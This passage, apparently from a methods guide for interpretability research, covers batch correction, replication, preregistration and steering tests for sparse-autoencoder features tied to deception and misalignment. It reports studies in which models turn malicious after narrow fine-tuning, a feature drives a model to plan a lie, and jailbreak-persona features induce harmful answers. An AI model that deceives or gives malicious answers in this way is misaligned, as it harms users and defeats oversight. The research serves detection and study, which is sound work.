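| 50% / 50% | 2,000 | 100% | 0.05 |
| 75% / 25% | 1,500 | 75% | 1 |
| 90% / 10% | 720 | 36% | 200 |
| 99% / 1% | 79 | 4% | 21,000 |
| 100% / 0% | 0 | 0% | No valid estimate |

With a single regression on both group and batch, only 0.05 unlinked features would pass on average in each of the first four rows. Its larger standard errors cause this reduction, but they also make it detect fewer of the linked features. The false findings in the last column come entirely from splitting the analysis into two steps, and the corrected data contain no sign of the problem.

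Oytam and colleagues describe another way that correction can make unaffected genes seem to differ between groups. If it mistakes real variation between samples for a batch effect and removes it, the samples in each group look more alike than they are. In their comparison, ComBat removed 48 percent of the variance from the dataset with the clearest batch effect and 49 percent from one with little sign of any. Their own method removed 37 and 17 percent, respectively. They tested only three datasets and were promoting a competitor to ComBat, but ComBat probably removed real variation from the dataset with little sign of a batch effect, because it removed about as much there as where the effect was clearest.

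### Adjusting SAE features for known covariates

*Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (Xu, Liu and Ai, 2026) applies similar adjustments to SAE features. Its SAE encodes numerical summaries of whole documents, so, like the reader-model approach described earlier, it describes texts rather than the model that wrote them. The researcher names covariates, such as topic or time period, and documents with the same covariate values form a stratum. The usual approach uses no covariates. It predicts which dataset a document comes from with a lasso, a penalized regression common in the knockoff method, and keeps the features with the largest weights.

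Their first method changes the data before this regression:

1. Within each stratum, subtract the average of every feature and the average of the label.
2. Give documents in rare strata more weight, so that each stratum counts about equally.
3. Run the lasso on the results.

Suppose a feature has a value of 3 on all sales replies and 1 on all neutral ones. After the first step it is zero everywhere, so the lasso ignores it. If all the replies in a stratum are deceptive, the label also becomes zero there and the stratum contributes nothing, which is the complete confounding problem again.

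The second method keeps the original data and adds the product of each feature with each covariate. It can find a feature that is more common in one dataset before 2011 and more common in the other afterward, even if the two differences cancel out overall.

The researchers tested both methods on summaries of bills from the US Congress, arranged so that the true differences were known. A language model scored from 0 to 1 how well each method's descriptions matched these differences. In the first test, the differences of interest were in social-policy topics, which were rare in one of the datasets. In the second, the direction of the differences reversed in 2011.

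| Method | Rare topics | Reversed direction |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary lasso | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Subtract averages and reweight | 0.73 | 0.45 |
| Add products with covariates | 0.36 | 0.60 |
| Descriptions written from examples of the true differences | 0.72 | 0.72 |

Each method helped only with the problem it was designed for, so a researcher has to judge beforehand whether a difference might change direction. The first test also favors the adjusted methods somewhat, because their covariates identified which topics mattered.

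Xu and colleagues then asked four experts to rate hypotheses about congressional speeches and mathematics lessons. Hypotheses that only the adjusted method found scored 3.10 out of 5 for helpfulness, compared with 2.50 for those that only the ordinary lasso found. This is weak evidence because there were only five hypotheses of each kind.

A contrast screen could use the method with little change, taking prompt template, topic or length band as covariates. Xu and colleagues warn that the method can't correct for covariates the researcher omits, and that very fine strata leave too few documents to compare.

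### Regenerating the data

Biologists correct their data because they often can't collect them again. Spielman and colleagues, for example, could no longer process the Asian samples alongside the European ones in 2003. With a language model, it is usually easy to run both datasets again under the same conditions.

Running the same text through the same model with the same settings gives the same activations, apart from tiny rounding differences. So if a researcher encoded the two datasets with different model versions, numerical precision or formatting around the text, they can remove that batch effect by rerunning both datasets under one setup, without any statistical correction.

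Recomputing doesn't help when the texts differ, but the researcher can often generate the missing texts. In the 90/10 example, generating 1,600 more replies for each of the two small cells gives a crossed design with 3,600 replies per side, five times the equivalent sample left after correction. The result then no longer depends on a correction. The new replies should come from a fresh run that covers all four cells, because otherwise the date of generation becomes another batch.

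This isn't always possible, because logs of real incidents are rare and a company may have retired the model that produced them. A model may also never deceive under neutral instructions, which leaves one cell empty however many replies the researcher samples. The only option then is to apply adjustment to the cells that overlap and limit the conclusion to them.

Deciding what to correct for is also harder in text than in genomics. A laboratory's processing date has nothing to do with a patient's biology, so removing its effect is always right in principle. But sales talk, like the shortness of refusals, may be part of the behavior being studied, so the researcher first has to judge whether it is a nuisance.

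## Replication on new data

Balanced datasets, many independent prompts and a correction for multiple tests make a screen more reliable. But the researcher still picks the top features because they scored well on one set of texts, so these features' scores on those texts are too high on average. Testing the chosen features on new texts removes this bias. What else a replication rules out depends on how much changes between the two tests.

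### The winner's curse

In a screen with 200 independent texts per side, the standard error of d (the typical size of its random error) is about √(2/200) = 0.1. The Bonferroni threshold for 65,536 features is a t of about 5, so a feature passes only if its estimated d is at least about 0.5.

A feature with a true d of 0.15 passes only if chance adds at least 0.35 to its estimate, which happens about once in 4,300 screens. If 10,000 such features were screened, two or three would pass. Their estimates would average about 0.53, or 3.5 times the true value, an overestimate that geneticists call the winner's curse.

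| Texts per side | True d | Chance of passing | Average estimate if it passes | Estimate ÷ true d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.15 | 0.02% | 0.53 | 3.5 |
| 200 | 0.30 | 2% | 0.54 | 1.8 |
| 200 | 0.50 | 50% | 0.58 | 1.2 |
| 200 | 0.80 | over 99% | 0.80 | 1.0 |
| 2,000 | 0.15 | 42% | 0.18 | 1.2 |

The bias is large when a feature would pass only by luck, and it disappears when the feature would pass anyway. A researcher who sees an estimate of 0.53 can't tell which of the first three rows it came from.

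An inflated estimate also leads to replications that are too small. If the true d were 0.53, fewer than 60 new texts per side would give an 80 percent chance of reaching p < 0.05. If the true d is 0.15, the same test has only about a 12 percent chance, and raising that to 80 percent would take about 700 texts per side. For this reason, *Genome-Wide Association Studies*, a textbook chapter, recommends that a replication have a larger sample than the original study.

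In another way, the second test is easier than the first, because it involves only one feature and needs no correction for 65,536 tests. Without that correction, an estimate of 0.2 is significant with 200 texts per side. The new estimate is also unbiased if the researcher reports it whether or not it is significant.

### Double dipping and sample splitting

Double dipping means using the same data to choose a feature and to measure how good it is. Suppose that none of the 65,536 features has anything to do with deception, and that their values are independent and follow a bell curve. With 200 texts per side, the top 100 features will still have an average absolute d of about 0.34. If the researcher adds up the ones that are higher on deceptive texts and subtracts the ones that are lower, the total will separate the two datasets with an AUROC of about 0.99, but on new texts the AUROC will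 be about 0.5.

The usual remedy is to split the data, choose features on one half and test them on the other, but this reduces power. With 2,000 replies per side, a feature with a true d of 0.15 passes Bonferroni correction 42 percent of the time. If the researcher chooses the top 100 features on one half and tests them on the other, with a Bonferroni correction for 100 tests, the chance falls to about 25 percent. It's usually better to choose features using all the existing replies and generate new ones for the test.

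The held-out half is also useful only once. If a researcher tests a feature on it, dislikes the result, changes the pooling method and tests again, they are using the held-out half for selection too.

**A random split keeps the confounds.** If the unbalanced sales-talk data is split at random, both halves will have nearly the same 90/10 imbalance. The feature that responds only to sales talk will therefore have a d of about 0.4 in both halves, with a t of about 9 in the second, so it will appear to replicate. Splitting also fails if replies to the same system prompt land in both halves, because a feature for used cars will then respond to used cars in the test data. Holding out whole prompts or templates fixes this second problem, but fixing the first requires data with a different imbalance or no imbalance.

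### What genetics learned

For decades, psychiatric geneticists tested a few candidate genes at a time, which they chose based on theories about the biology of depression. They most often chose a gene that helps recycle serotonin. Many studies reported significant associations, but attempts to repeat them gave inconsistent results.

Border and colleagues (2019), in *No Support for Historical Candidate Gene or Candidate Gene-by-Interaction Hypotheses*, tested 18 genes for links to depression, each already studied at least ten times. They followed a preregistered plan and used samples of 62,138 to 443,264 people. They found no clear evidence that any of the well-known variants affected depression, alone or in combination with stressful experiences. As a set, the 18 genes were no more associated with depression than other genes.

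The early studies were far too small. The strongest variant known by then raised the odds of depression by only about 4 percent, and detecting it reliably would take about 34,000 people. In a review of 103 studies of interactions between genes and environment, the median sample was 345. In that review, 96 percent of first tests of an interaction were significant, but only 27 percent of replication attempts were. Border and colleagues showed that measurement error was unlikely to explain their results, although defenders of the candidate genes argued that large studies measure depression too crudely.

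These findings failed to replicate even though they had plausible biological explanations, and a feature with a plausible label can fail in the same way. If a feature near the top of a noisy ranking is labeled "concealing information", the label makes it more interesting but doesn't make its estimated d more accurate.

Geneticists then moved to genome-wide association studies, which test hundreds of thousands of variants or more without a prior theory, much as a contrast screen does with features. The standard threshold became p < 5 × 10⁻⁸, which is 0.05 divided by a million, roughly the number of independent common variants. They also agreed on what should count as a replication. The NCI-NHGRI Working Group on Replication in Association Studies (2007), in *Replicating genotype–phenotype associations*, proposed criteria that translate easily to features:

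| Criterion for a genetic variant | Equivalent for a feature |
|---|---|
| A sample large enough to tell the proposed effect from no effect | Enough new prompts to detect a d well below the first estimate |
| Preferably an independent dataset, not half of one study | Newly written prompts, not held-out replies |
| The same or a very similar trait | The same definition of deception |
| The same variant, or one that people nearly always inherit with it | The same feature, or one that fires on nearly the same texts |
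| The same direction and a similar effect size | Again more active on deceptive replies, with a similar d |
| Significance with the original genetic model first | Significance with the original pooling and score first |

The requirement to test the same variant came from experience with genes like DTNBP1. Researchers first linked DTNBP1 to schizophrenia in Irish families. Other European studies then reported confirming the link, but each found different risk variants. The equivalent mistake here would be to count a second screen as a replication when it returns a different feature that also has "deception" in its label.

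The criterion of a similar effect size should allow for some difference, because the winner's curse makes a smaller second estimate likely even when the effect is real. Failed replications also need careful interpretation. *Is Replication the Gold Standard for Validating Genome-Wide Association Findings?* argues that genome-wide results are very difficult to replicate even in powerful, well-designed studies. The working group considered a negative result meaningful only if the new study had enough power and a comparable population, and it urged journals to publish such results.

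### Unstable lists and lucky signatures

Two screens can return different lists even if neither contains a false finding. Suppose 50 features are linked to deception, each with a true d of 0.15. With 2,000 replies per side and a Bonferroni correction, each screen finds about 21 of them, and only about 9 appear on both lists. Cancer researchers had the same problem with genes that predict survival. Ein-Dor, Zuk and Domany calculated in 2006 that breast cancer studies would need several thousand patients for two gene lists to typically share half their genes.

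Haider, Wang and colleagues (2014), in *A multi-gene signature predicts outcome in patients with pancreatic ductal adenocarcinoma*, found almost no overlap among published gene signatures for that cancer. They built a 36-gene signature from 70 patients and tested it on four other groups of patients. It predicted survival in three groups, with hazard ratios from 1.96 to 2.77, but not in the fourth, where the ratio was 1.25.

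They then generated over 5 million random signatures, each by drawing 225 genes at random and applying the same procedure that had produced their own signature. Of these random signatures, 1,138 predicted survival in all three groups where the real signature had worked. None predicted survival in the fourth group after correction for multiple tests.

A share of 1,138 in 5 million is tiny, so success in three groups is still decent evidence for a signature chosen beforehand. But it is poor evidence if the researcher chose the signature because of that success, since the three groups were then part of the search and only the fourth is a replication. The same applies to a researcher who screens features on three deception datasets and reports those that pass on all three.

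The failure in the fourth group is weak evidence on its own. The group had only 30 patients, and the 95 percent confidence interval for the real signature's hazard ratio ran from 0.58 to 2.68, which includes all but the highest of the other groups' hazard ratios. These patients had also received no chemotherapy after surgery, and more of them had high-grade tumors.

### Grades of replication for a feature

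"It replicated" can mean several things for an SAE feature, depending on what the researcher changed:

1. **Held-out texts.** New replies to the same kinds of prompts rule out luck in the selection.
2. **New templates.** New wording and scenarios rule out features that respond to the original ones.
3. **Another team's data.** A different group's definition of deception and way of producing it rule out one team's habits.
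4. **Another SAE.** A new random seed or dictionary size rules out accidents of SAE training.
5. **Another model.** This tests whether the finding is about language models generally or only about one of them.

A feature can pass a later grade and fail an earlier one. For example, if the researcher reuses the unbalanced texts, a feature that responds to sales talk may well rank first with every seed and in every model. The first three grades change the texts and the last two change the network, so a strong replication needs at least one grade of each kind.

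**New texts.** Even the first grade is hard to meet. The replication rate in Schessl's held-out conversations was 57 percent. The sensitivity test used by Tian and colleagues gives a rough upper limit on how often features fire on new wording, because the generated texts closely resembled each feature's own examples. Features from dictionaries of about 65,000 features fired on 92 to 94 percent of these texts on average, compared with 85 to 87 percent for dictionaries of about 1 million. The decline held after they controlled for how often the features fire. Larger dictionaries offer more specific candidates, but each candidate tends to miss more of the texts it should fire on.

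Using datasets from different sources can change the ranking much more. Ma and colleagues' two lists of reasoning features, each from a different dataset, had little overlap. But the datasets also differed in topic, so who built them may not fully explain the difference.

SAEs trained from different random seeds can learn different features, because the seed sets their initial weights. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs on the same activations in the same order, changing only the seed. They matched each feature in one SAE to a feature in the other to maximize overall similarity, once using encoder weights and once using decoder directions. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner in both matchings, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

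By this rule, two SAEs with about 32,000 features each for Pythia-160M, a small language model, shared 42 percent of their features. For Llama 3 8B, with about 131,000 features per SAE, the share was 30 percent. Among nine SAEs trained on Pythia, about 35 percent of the features in any one had no partner in the other eight. Larger dictionaries overlapped less, and longer training increased the overlap. An older SAE design with the penalty described earlier was more stable than TopK, which keeps a fixed number of the largest activations.

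A feature can have a good label and still not reappear in a second SAE. One feature responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.865 out of 1 for predicting where it fired. The closest feature in the second SAE had a cosine similarity of 0.10 with it and responded to fragments inside longer words.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) report a more encouraging result in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 SAEs with 16,384 features each on GPT-2 and found that a feature had a match in about 75 percent of the other SAEs on average. Most features reappeared in nearly every SAE or in almost none. The higher figure probably reflects the smaller dictionary, the different model and a looser matching rule that compared only decoder directions.

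The unstable features fired on 0.18 percent of tokens, compared with 0.44 percent for stable ones. Removing four times as many unstable features, to compensate for their lower firing rate, still harmed the reconstruction and the model's predictions much less. The word "substring" appeared in 38.9 percent of the labels of unstable features and 11.3 percent of those of stable ones. GPT-5 could tell the two kinds apart with 88 percent accuracy from the label alone.

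A feature that fails to reappear may still reflect something real in the model. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable features of one SAE together covered much the same region of activation space as those of another, though the two SAEs divided that region differently. If a deception feature has no match under a new seed, the researcher should check whether several features together, or a probe, still separate the new texts. If they do, the claim would be about that region rather than one feature.

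The practical test is to run the same texts through several SAEs and check whether a matching feature ranks near the top in each. In an SAE with a larger dictionary, the match may be a group of narrower features. The features an SAE learns depend on its training data as well as its seed, so ideally the SAEs should not all be trained on the same data.

To replicate a result on a second model, the researcher has to rerun the whole screen on that model and then compare how the top features of each model respond to the same texts. Features can't be matched across models by index or cosine similarity, because each model numbers its features separately and their directions lie in different spaces. If the activations of two features rise and fall together across thousands of texts, including ones unrelated to deception, the features are probably counterparts.

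### The same data, analyzed differently

Results can also change when the data and the model stay the same. The best measurements of this are for circuits, which are sets of connections between model components that together produce a behavior. Finding a circuit is much like running a contrast screen, because in both the researcher scores many candidates, averages the scores over a dataset and keeps the highest-scoring ones.

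Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, repeated circuit searches on three simple tasks in three small models. They measured agreement with the Jaccard index, the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. When they resampled the examples with replacement and searched again, the average index was 0.56. With paraphrased prompts, it was 0.80. Changing the search settings could lower agreement further. On one task, a circuit found with one variant of the settings had an index of 0.086 with the most typical circuit, even though both reproduced the model's behavior about equally well.

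Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable if the average Jaccard index is above 0.8 over at least 100 resamples. Two top-100 lists of features have an index of 0.8 if they share about 89 features, and 0.56 if they share about 72. A researcher can compute the index for a contrast screen by resampling the prompts, which takes very little computation because the activations can be reused.

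In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) crossed seven kinds of analysis choices, all from published code, to get 15,840 ways of finding one circuit in GPT-2. Of these, 7,561 returned a circuit. A fixed rule turned each circuit into a short statement about its size and which layers it mainly used. Two randomly chosen analyses gave different statements 73 percent of the time. The most common statement was that the circuit mainly used early layers, and the next most common was that it mainly used late ones.

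Much of this disagreement came from circuit size. Among circuits of the same size, the rate fell to 27 percent, compared with 42 percent for random circuits, so the searches did better than random selection. The study covers one model and one task, and a contrast screen makes simpler measurements than a circuit search. But a screen also involves many choices, since three ways of pooling, five scores, two token ranges and four layers allow 120 different screens of the same texts.

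### Preregistration

These choices are a problem for replication because a researcher can make them after seeing the new data. If someone tests a useless feature in ten ways, each with an independent 5 percent chance of success, at least one succeeds 40 percent of the time. Preregistration prevents this by fixing the test in a dated public document before the new data exist. For a feature from a contrast screen, the document could read as follows:

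- **Feature:** number 31,207 in a named SAE at a named layer.
- **Direction:** more active on deceptive replies than on honest ones.
- **Score:** Cohen's d on the maximum activation over the reply, leaving out the prompt.
- **Data:** 300 new system prompts per side, one reply each, from templates that played no part in the screen.
- **Threshold:** success if d is positive with a one-sided p below 0.05.
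- **Exclusions:** replies that two judges disagree about, before anyone looks at the activations.

If the replies are independent, this test has about a 79 percent chance of success when the true d is 0.2 and a 98 percent chance when it is 0.3. A researcher who registers ten features should divide the 0.05 threshold by ten. If a monitor will use the feature, the document should also fix the activation level that triggers an alarm, because a level chosen using the new data will seem to work better than it does.

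For example, Mahale published the study's plan before the main run, with a threshold for each hypothesis, and drafted an abstract for each possible outcome so that neither could later be presented as a surprise. Mahale also recorded every departure from the plan in a dated file, noting whether the decision came before or after seeing the result.

Mahale's study also shows that a preregistered test can mislead. In one planned comparison, the circuits looked less consistent than random ones, with 73 percent disagreement against 68 percent. This was an artifact of circuit size, and the order reversed when Mahale compared circuits of equal size. Mahale reported both results and stated which one was planned. Researchers can still add analyses after preregistering a test, and readers can use the plan to tell which ones were added.

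Preregistration is easier to cheat on in studies of language models than in studies of patients, because a researcher can generate 300 replies, look at the result and then write the plan, all in one afternoon. Having another team write the prompts after the plan is public mostly solves this problem, and it also moves the replication from the second grade to the third.

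## Testing whether a feature changes behavior

A feature can pass every grade of replication and still not affect the behavior, like the apology feature that accompanied refusals without causing them. The model may also use the feature's information for something else. For example, a model that refuses requests about weapons also represents the topic, so a weapons feature will keep predicting refusals on new data even if other features cause them. More texts can't show whether a feature affects the behavior, so the researcher has to edit the feature and see whether the behavior changes.

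### Why observed activations can't predict an edit

A screen uses activations from real texts, but steering can move activations to values where there is no data. Suppose a layer has only two activations. One text gives (0, 0) and an output of 0, and another gives (1, 0) and an output of 1. The output could equal the first activation, or the first plus five times the second. Both formulas fit both texts, so no statistic computed from these two texts can tell them apart. But adding 1 to the second activation would change the output by 0 under the first formula and by 5 under the second.

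This is a small case of the result by Guo and colleagues mentioned earlier, which they call non-identification. Let F(x) be the model's output for activations x, let x₁ be the activations on one observed text, and let v be any direction in which the observed activations don't vary. Then the function

F′(x) = F(x) + v · (x − x₁)

gives the same output as F on every observed text, because the added term is zero there. But the effect of an edit Δ differs between the two functions by v · Δ. A suitable v can therefore make the effect any number, positive or negative, unless the average edit is a combination of differences between observed activations. Every correlation and t-statistic stays the same.

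Small datasets easily meet this condition. The residual streams in the study have between 768 and 4,096 numbers per token, but n texts can differ in at most n − 1 directions. Guo and colleagues compared prompts with the same task, answer and length, which left at most eleven evaluation prompts in a group. Over 99.9 percent of a steering edit typically lay outside the directions in which those prompts varied.

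The theorem is less of a problem in practice. It allows any F′ as the model, but training would probably never produce most of them. With tens of thousands of varied texts, the activations may also vary at least slightly in every direction, in which case the argument no longer applies. And anyone who has the model's weights can compute how the output responds.

### Intervention attribution

The computation uses the gradient ∇F(x), a list of slopes that gives how fast the output changes as each activation changes. Guo and colleagues define the intervention attribution of an edit as

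α = average over texts of Δ(x) · ∇F(x)

where Δ(x) is the change that the edit makes to a text's activations. For steering, Δ is the same on every text. For ablation, it is the feature's contribution with the sign reversed, so it is zero wherever the feature is inactive. One backward pass per text, the same kind of computation that training uses, gives the slopes needed for every feature in the dictionary. The attribution is the effect the edit would have if the output kept changing at its initial rate, so it is only sure to be accurate for small edits.

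They compare it with what a probe would predict, which is the slope of a regression of the output on the feature's activation, multiplied by the average edit. The gap between the two predictions splits exactly into three terms:

probe prediction − attribution = Stein residual + omitted-variable term − edit-gradient covariance

The Stein residual arises because a line fitted across texts can have a different slope from the model's response at each text. The omitted-variable term arises when the probe's estimate of a feature's effect includes the effect of something else that varies with the feature but that the edit doesn't change. The edit-gradient covariance arises when the edit is largest on the texts where the model is most or least sensitive. The table gives the paper's toy example of each term and the actual average effect of the edit.

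| Term | Activations | Output | Edit | Probe predicts | Attribution | Actual effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stein residual | x is −1 or 1 | x³ | Add 1 to x | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Omitted variable | x₁ and x₂ are always equal | x₂ | Add 1 to x₁ | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Edit-gradient covariance | x is 0 or 2 | x²/4 | Set x to 0 | −0.5 | −1 | −0.5 |

In the first row, the line through the two points has a slope of 1, but the curve is three times as steep at both points. In the second row, x₁ predicts the output perfectly but has no influence on it. In the third row, ablation changes nothing where x is 0, and the output is steepest where x is 2. Multiplying the average edit by the average slope therefore gives a different answer from multiplying each edit by its own slope and then averaging.

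In the third row, the probe happens to be exactly right, and the attribution is twice the true effect because the curve flattens as x falls toward zero. So a gap between the two doesn't always mean the probe is wrong.

The omitted-variable case is probably the most familiar one for SAE features. When an SAE splits a concept into two features, both may fire on the same texts while the output depends on only one. The omitted-variable term also appears when a probe reads one token and the edit changes others. A Stein residual appears when the output responds nonlinearly to a feature, and ablating a feature that rarely fires can produce a large covariance.

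### Results on four models

Guo and colleagues tested these predictions on GPT-2, Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, using one SAE per model. The eleven tasks included naming capital cities, finding antonyms and adding numbers. The outcome was the log-probability of the correct answer, measured in standard deviations within each task.

For features with large probe slopes, the attribution matched the effect of small steering edits almost exactly, while the probe slope was typically 130 to 400 times too large. The attribution's match is expected because a gradient is by definition the response to a tiny edit, and these edits typically changed the answer's probability by less than 0.1 percent.

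Larger edits are a better test. The researchers steered features chosen by a statistical discovery method, adding each feature's highest observed activation. The measured effect differed from the attribution by more than half for 4 to 24 percent of the features, depending on the model. At five times that activation, the share rose to 65 to 74 percent. The secrecy feature in Claude 3 Sonnet made the model plan a lie at about five times its highest activation, so the gradient would not have reliably predicted that effect.

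They also ablated features one at a time. Among ablations that had any effect, the gradient predicted its direction 91 to 97 percent of the time and the probe only 17 to 35 percent. The probe scored below 50 percent because it used only the last token of the prompt, where many features were inactive. For those features it predicted no change, which counted as wrong. Averaging over all the tokens nearly eliminated predictions of no change, but the direction predicted by these probes still differed from the attribution in 16 to 54 percent of cases.

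In a final comparison, they used part of the prompts to choose up to ten features per task with each of six methods, then ablated each set on the remaining prompts. In all 28 combinations of model and task, the sets chosen by attribution had larger effects than those chosen by correlation, a rank test or the probe's slope.

The method closest to a contrast screen, which compared a feature's average activation on the prompts with the highest and lowest outcomes, did better, but attribution still beat it in 24 of the 28 combinations. The average effect of the contrast method's sets ranged from 0.07 to 0.52 standard deviations across models, compared with 0.31 to 2.17 for attribution. The two were about equal on Gemma-2-2B, and attribution's overall advantage was not significant after correction for five comparisons. The comparison also favored attribution because its sets were the ones it predicted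 would have the largest effects.

Comparing activations identifies some features that affect behavior, but it is an inefficient way to rank features. A researcher with access to the weights could use a contrast screen to find candidates, rank them by attribution, and then test them by running the actual edits at the intended strength.

### Model diffing followed by steering

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, ran a much larger screen at OpenAI and then steered with the candidates. They studied emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow kind of bad answer, such as insecure code or wrong car-repair advice, starts giving malicious answers to unrelated questions. Their method, model diffing, runs the same prompts through a model before and after fine-tuning:

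1. They ran GPT-4o and nine misaligned versions of it on 44 prompts that might elicit malicious answers, and averaged each of 2.1 million features over the tokens.
2. They ranked the features by how much their activity had increased and kept the top 1,000.
3. They steered the original GPT-4o with each of these at one fixed strength and kept the 40 that produced the most misalignment.
4. For each of the 40, they tried 15 strengths and chose the highest that left at most 10 percent of answers incoherent.
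5. They kept the ten features with the strongest effect.

The strongest feature, "toxic persona", activates on quotations from morally questionable characters. Steering toward it made the original model give malicious answers, and steering away from it suppressed such answers in the misaligned versions. Together, these results are better evidence that the feature changes behavior than either is alone.

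The size of the increase was a poor guide to the effect of steering. The toxic persona feature ranked tenth, and none of the nine features above it made the final list of ten. The last of those ten ranked 573rd. If Wang and colleagues had steered only the top 100, they would have missed six of the ten.

The same 44 prompts were used to rank the features, select them by steering and compute their final scores, so the winner's curse applies here too. Suppose a model gives bad answers 1 percent of the time, and a researcher steers it with 1,000 features that have no effect, sampling one answer to each of 44 prompts for each feature. About ten features will produce three or more bad answers by luck. Luck is unlikely to explain the toxic persona feature's score, given its opposite effect in the misaligned models, but the weaker features' scores may be too high.

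On a larger set of 179 prompts, which partly overlapped with the first, the toxic persona feature increased recommendations of illegal acts but not factual errors, while a sarcasm feature increased factual errors. Describing both as features that "control misalignment" hides this difference.

### The follow-up on open models

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, repeated this approach on four open models with 7 to 27 billion parameters. They compared each model trained on harmful medical, legal or security advice with one trained on good advice in the same field. This comparison removes changes that come only from training on text in that field, such as medical text.

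From the 200 features with the largest increases in activity and the 200 with the largest decreases in each field, they picked about 30 per model whose labels suggested something relevant, such as jailbreaks, manipulation or refusal. Steering toward these features caused misalignment for only 25 of the 126. The size of the change in activity again did not predict the steering effect. Steering toward the strongest feature, for a harmful jailbreak persona in Gemma 3 27B, produced misaligned answers 62 percent of the time, compared with at most 35 percent after harmful fine-tuning.

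Vetter and colleagues also steered 50 features per model, chosen at random from the same top-200 lists. They report this comparison for three models, using each feature's highest misalignment rate among the steering strengths that kept incoherence at or below 10 percent.

| Model | Features chosen by label | Random features from the same lists |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 4.63% | 0.06% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.22% | 0.06% |
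| Qwen 2.5 7B | 3.28% | 0.20% |

A permutation test gave a p-value below 0.001 for the overall difference. This is good evidence that strong edits don't cause misalignment merely by disrupting the model. But both groups came from the same lists, so the result shows the value of choosing features by label, not the value of the ranking. Vetter and colleagues also tried extra strengths for promising features, which may have slightly raised those features' highest rates.

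In the white-box section of the Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card, which covers tests on the model's internal activity, Anthropic used ten random features as a similar control, and suppressing them produced no misconduct. Ten features are enough to show that suppression doesn't commonly cause misconduct. But even a candidate that has a larger effect than all ten has a p-value of 1/11, or about 0.09, by the formula used for shuffled labels.

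### What a sound test needs

Random features are a useful control for steering and ablation, as they are for differences in activity, but their edits have to be the same size as the candidate's. A larger edit usually disrupts the model more, so a strongly active feature could change behavior more than random ones for that reason alone. For steering, the researcher can scale every direction to the same length. For ablation, the size of the edit depends on how strongly the feature fires, so the random features' squared contributions, summed over the tokens, should be similar to the candidate's.

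But a large change in activations may have little effect on behavior. In the example about Turkey, ablating the top-ranked feature changed the activations four times as much as ablating the 23rd, yet barely affected the answer.

The test also needs several edit strengths, since a weak edit may do nothing and a very strong one will break any model. The random features should be tested over the same range of strengths, with the same rule for choosing the best one. Otherwise, the candidate feature gets more chances to succeed.

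A limit on incoherent answers, like the one in both emergent misalignment studies, catches garbled text but not a loss of knowledge or reasoning. Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) checked for this loss more directly. It steered Claude 3 Sonnet with 29 features related to social bias and politics and measured the model's accuracy on two standard tests, one of general knowledge and one of biomedical questions. Accuracy held up fairly well at steering factors between −5 and 5 and fell sharply beyond that. The range was the same for all 29 features, but the units are specific to that setup, so other researchers have to find their own range.

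Even within this range, some features had unexpected effects. Raising a "gender bias awareness" feature from −5 to 5 increased measured gender bias by 10 percent and age bias by 13 percent. An anti-abortion feature increased anti-immigration answers by 21.6 percent, while a feature about immigration itself increased them by only 3.9 percent. The texts that activate a feature therefore don't reliably predict what steering with it will do.

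With 29 features and many kinds of bias to examine, some effect will seem meaningful afterward, which is one reason to preregister the outcome measure of a steering test too. The plan should also name the grader and a few unrelated behaviors that the edit should not change. Vetter and colleagues took their main questions and thresholds from earlier work, which limits the freedom to choose an outcome after seeing the results.

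Finally, the researcher has to correct for the number of features steered. With ten candidates and a Bonferroni correction, each needs a p-value of at most 0.005, so a candidate can pass this kind of test only if there are at least 199 random features to compare it with. With 1,000 candidates, the minimum is 19,999. It takes much less compute to steer the 1,000 once as a screen, keep the best ten, and test those on new prompts against 199 random features.

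### What failed and successful edits mean

If ablating a feature changes nothing, the feature may still help produce the behavior. Suppose the output equals the larger of two features' activations, and both are 1. Ablating either one leaves the output at 1, but ablating both lowers it to 0. Split features could easily behave this way. If a large dictionary divides deception into eleven narrower features, for example, the other ten may be enough to sustain the behavior when one is ablated.

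The dictionary may also miss the information. Guo and colleagues, for example, ablated features but kept the part of the activations that the SAE fails to reconstruct. In the Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries, this part accounted for up to 35 percent of the variance, and a behavior could depend on it. An edit can also fail because the researcher made it at the wrong layer or tokens, or tested it on too few texts to detect a moderate effect.

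Ablating related features together addresses redundancy, but the results are harder to predict. On one prompt about Italy, Guo and colleagues ablated two different sets of ten features. Both edits made "Italian" less likely, although the gradient predictions for the single features added up to an increase. Group ablations also need their own control, such as equally large edits to random groups with the same number of features.

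A successful edit shows that the feature can produce the behavior, but the model may normally produce it in another way. In the follow-up on open models, steering away from the features that best induced misalignment in Gemma 2 and Qwen did not reliably suppress it in the misaligned versions. It should have worked better if those versions had depended on these features.

An edit may also change only how a model words its answers. Steering with the toxic persona feature made GPT-4o sound like a comically evil character, and Gemma 3 under its jailbreak persona sometimes added that its cruel plans were hypothetical. A grader may count such answers as misaligned even if the model would not act any differently. Wang and colleagues reduced this problem by putting obviously satirical or absurd answers in a separate category from malicious ones.

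Guo and colleagues measure the probability of one exact answer, which is even more sensitive to wording. If an edit made the model start with "the Turkish language" instead of "Turkish", the model would appear to have lost knowledge.

To test a claim about behavior, it's better to measure something that style can't change, such as whether the model runs a forbidden command. If the only outcome is text, the researcher can have another model rewrite every answer in a neutral tone before grading, then check whether the effect remains.

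## Refusal features

Researchers usually look for refusal features by comparing a model's activations on harmful and harmless requests. The harmful ones tend to come from test collections such as AdvBench, and the harmless ones from Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) compares 450 requests from each. *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms* (Siu, Grant-Richards and colleagues, 2026) compares six harmful collections with Alpaca.

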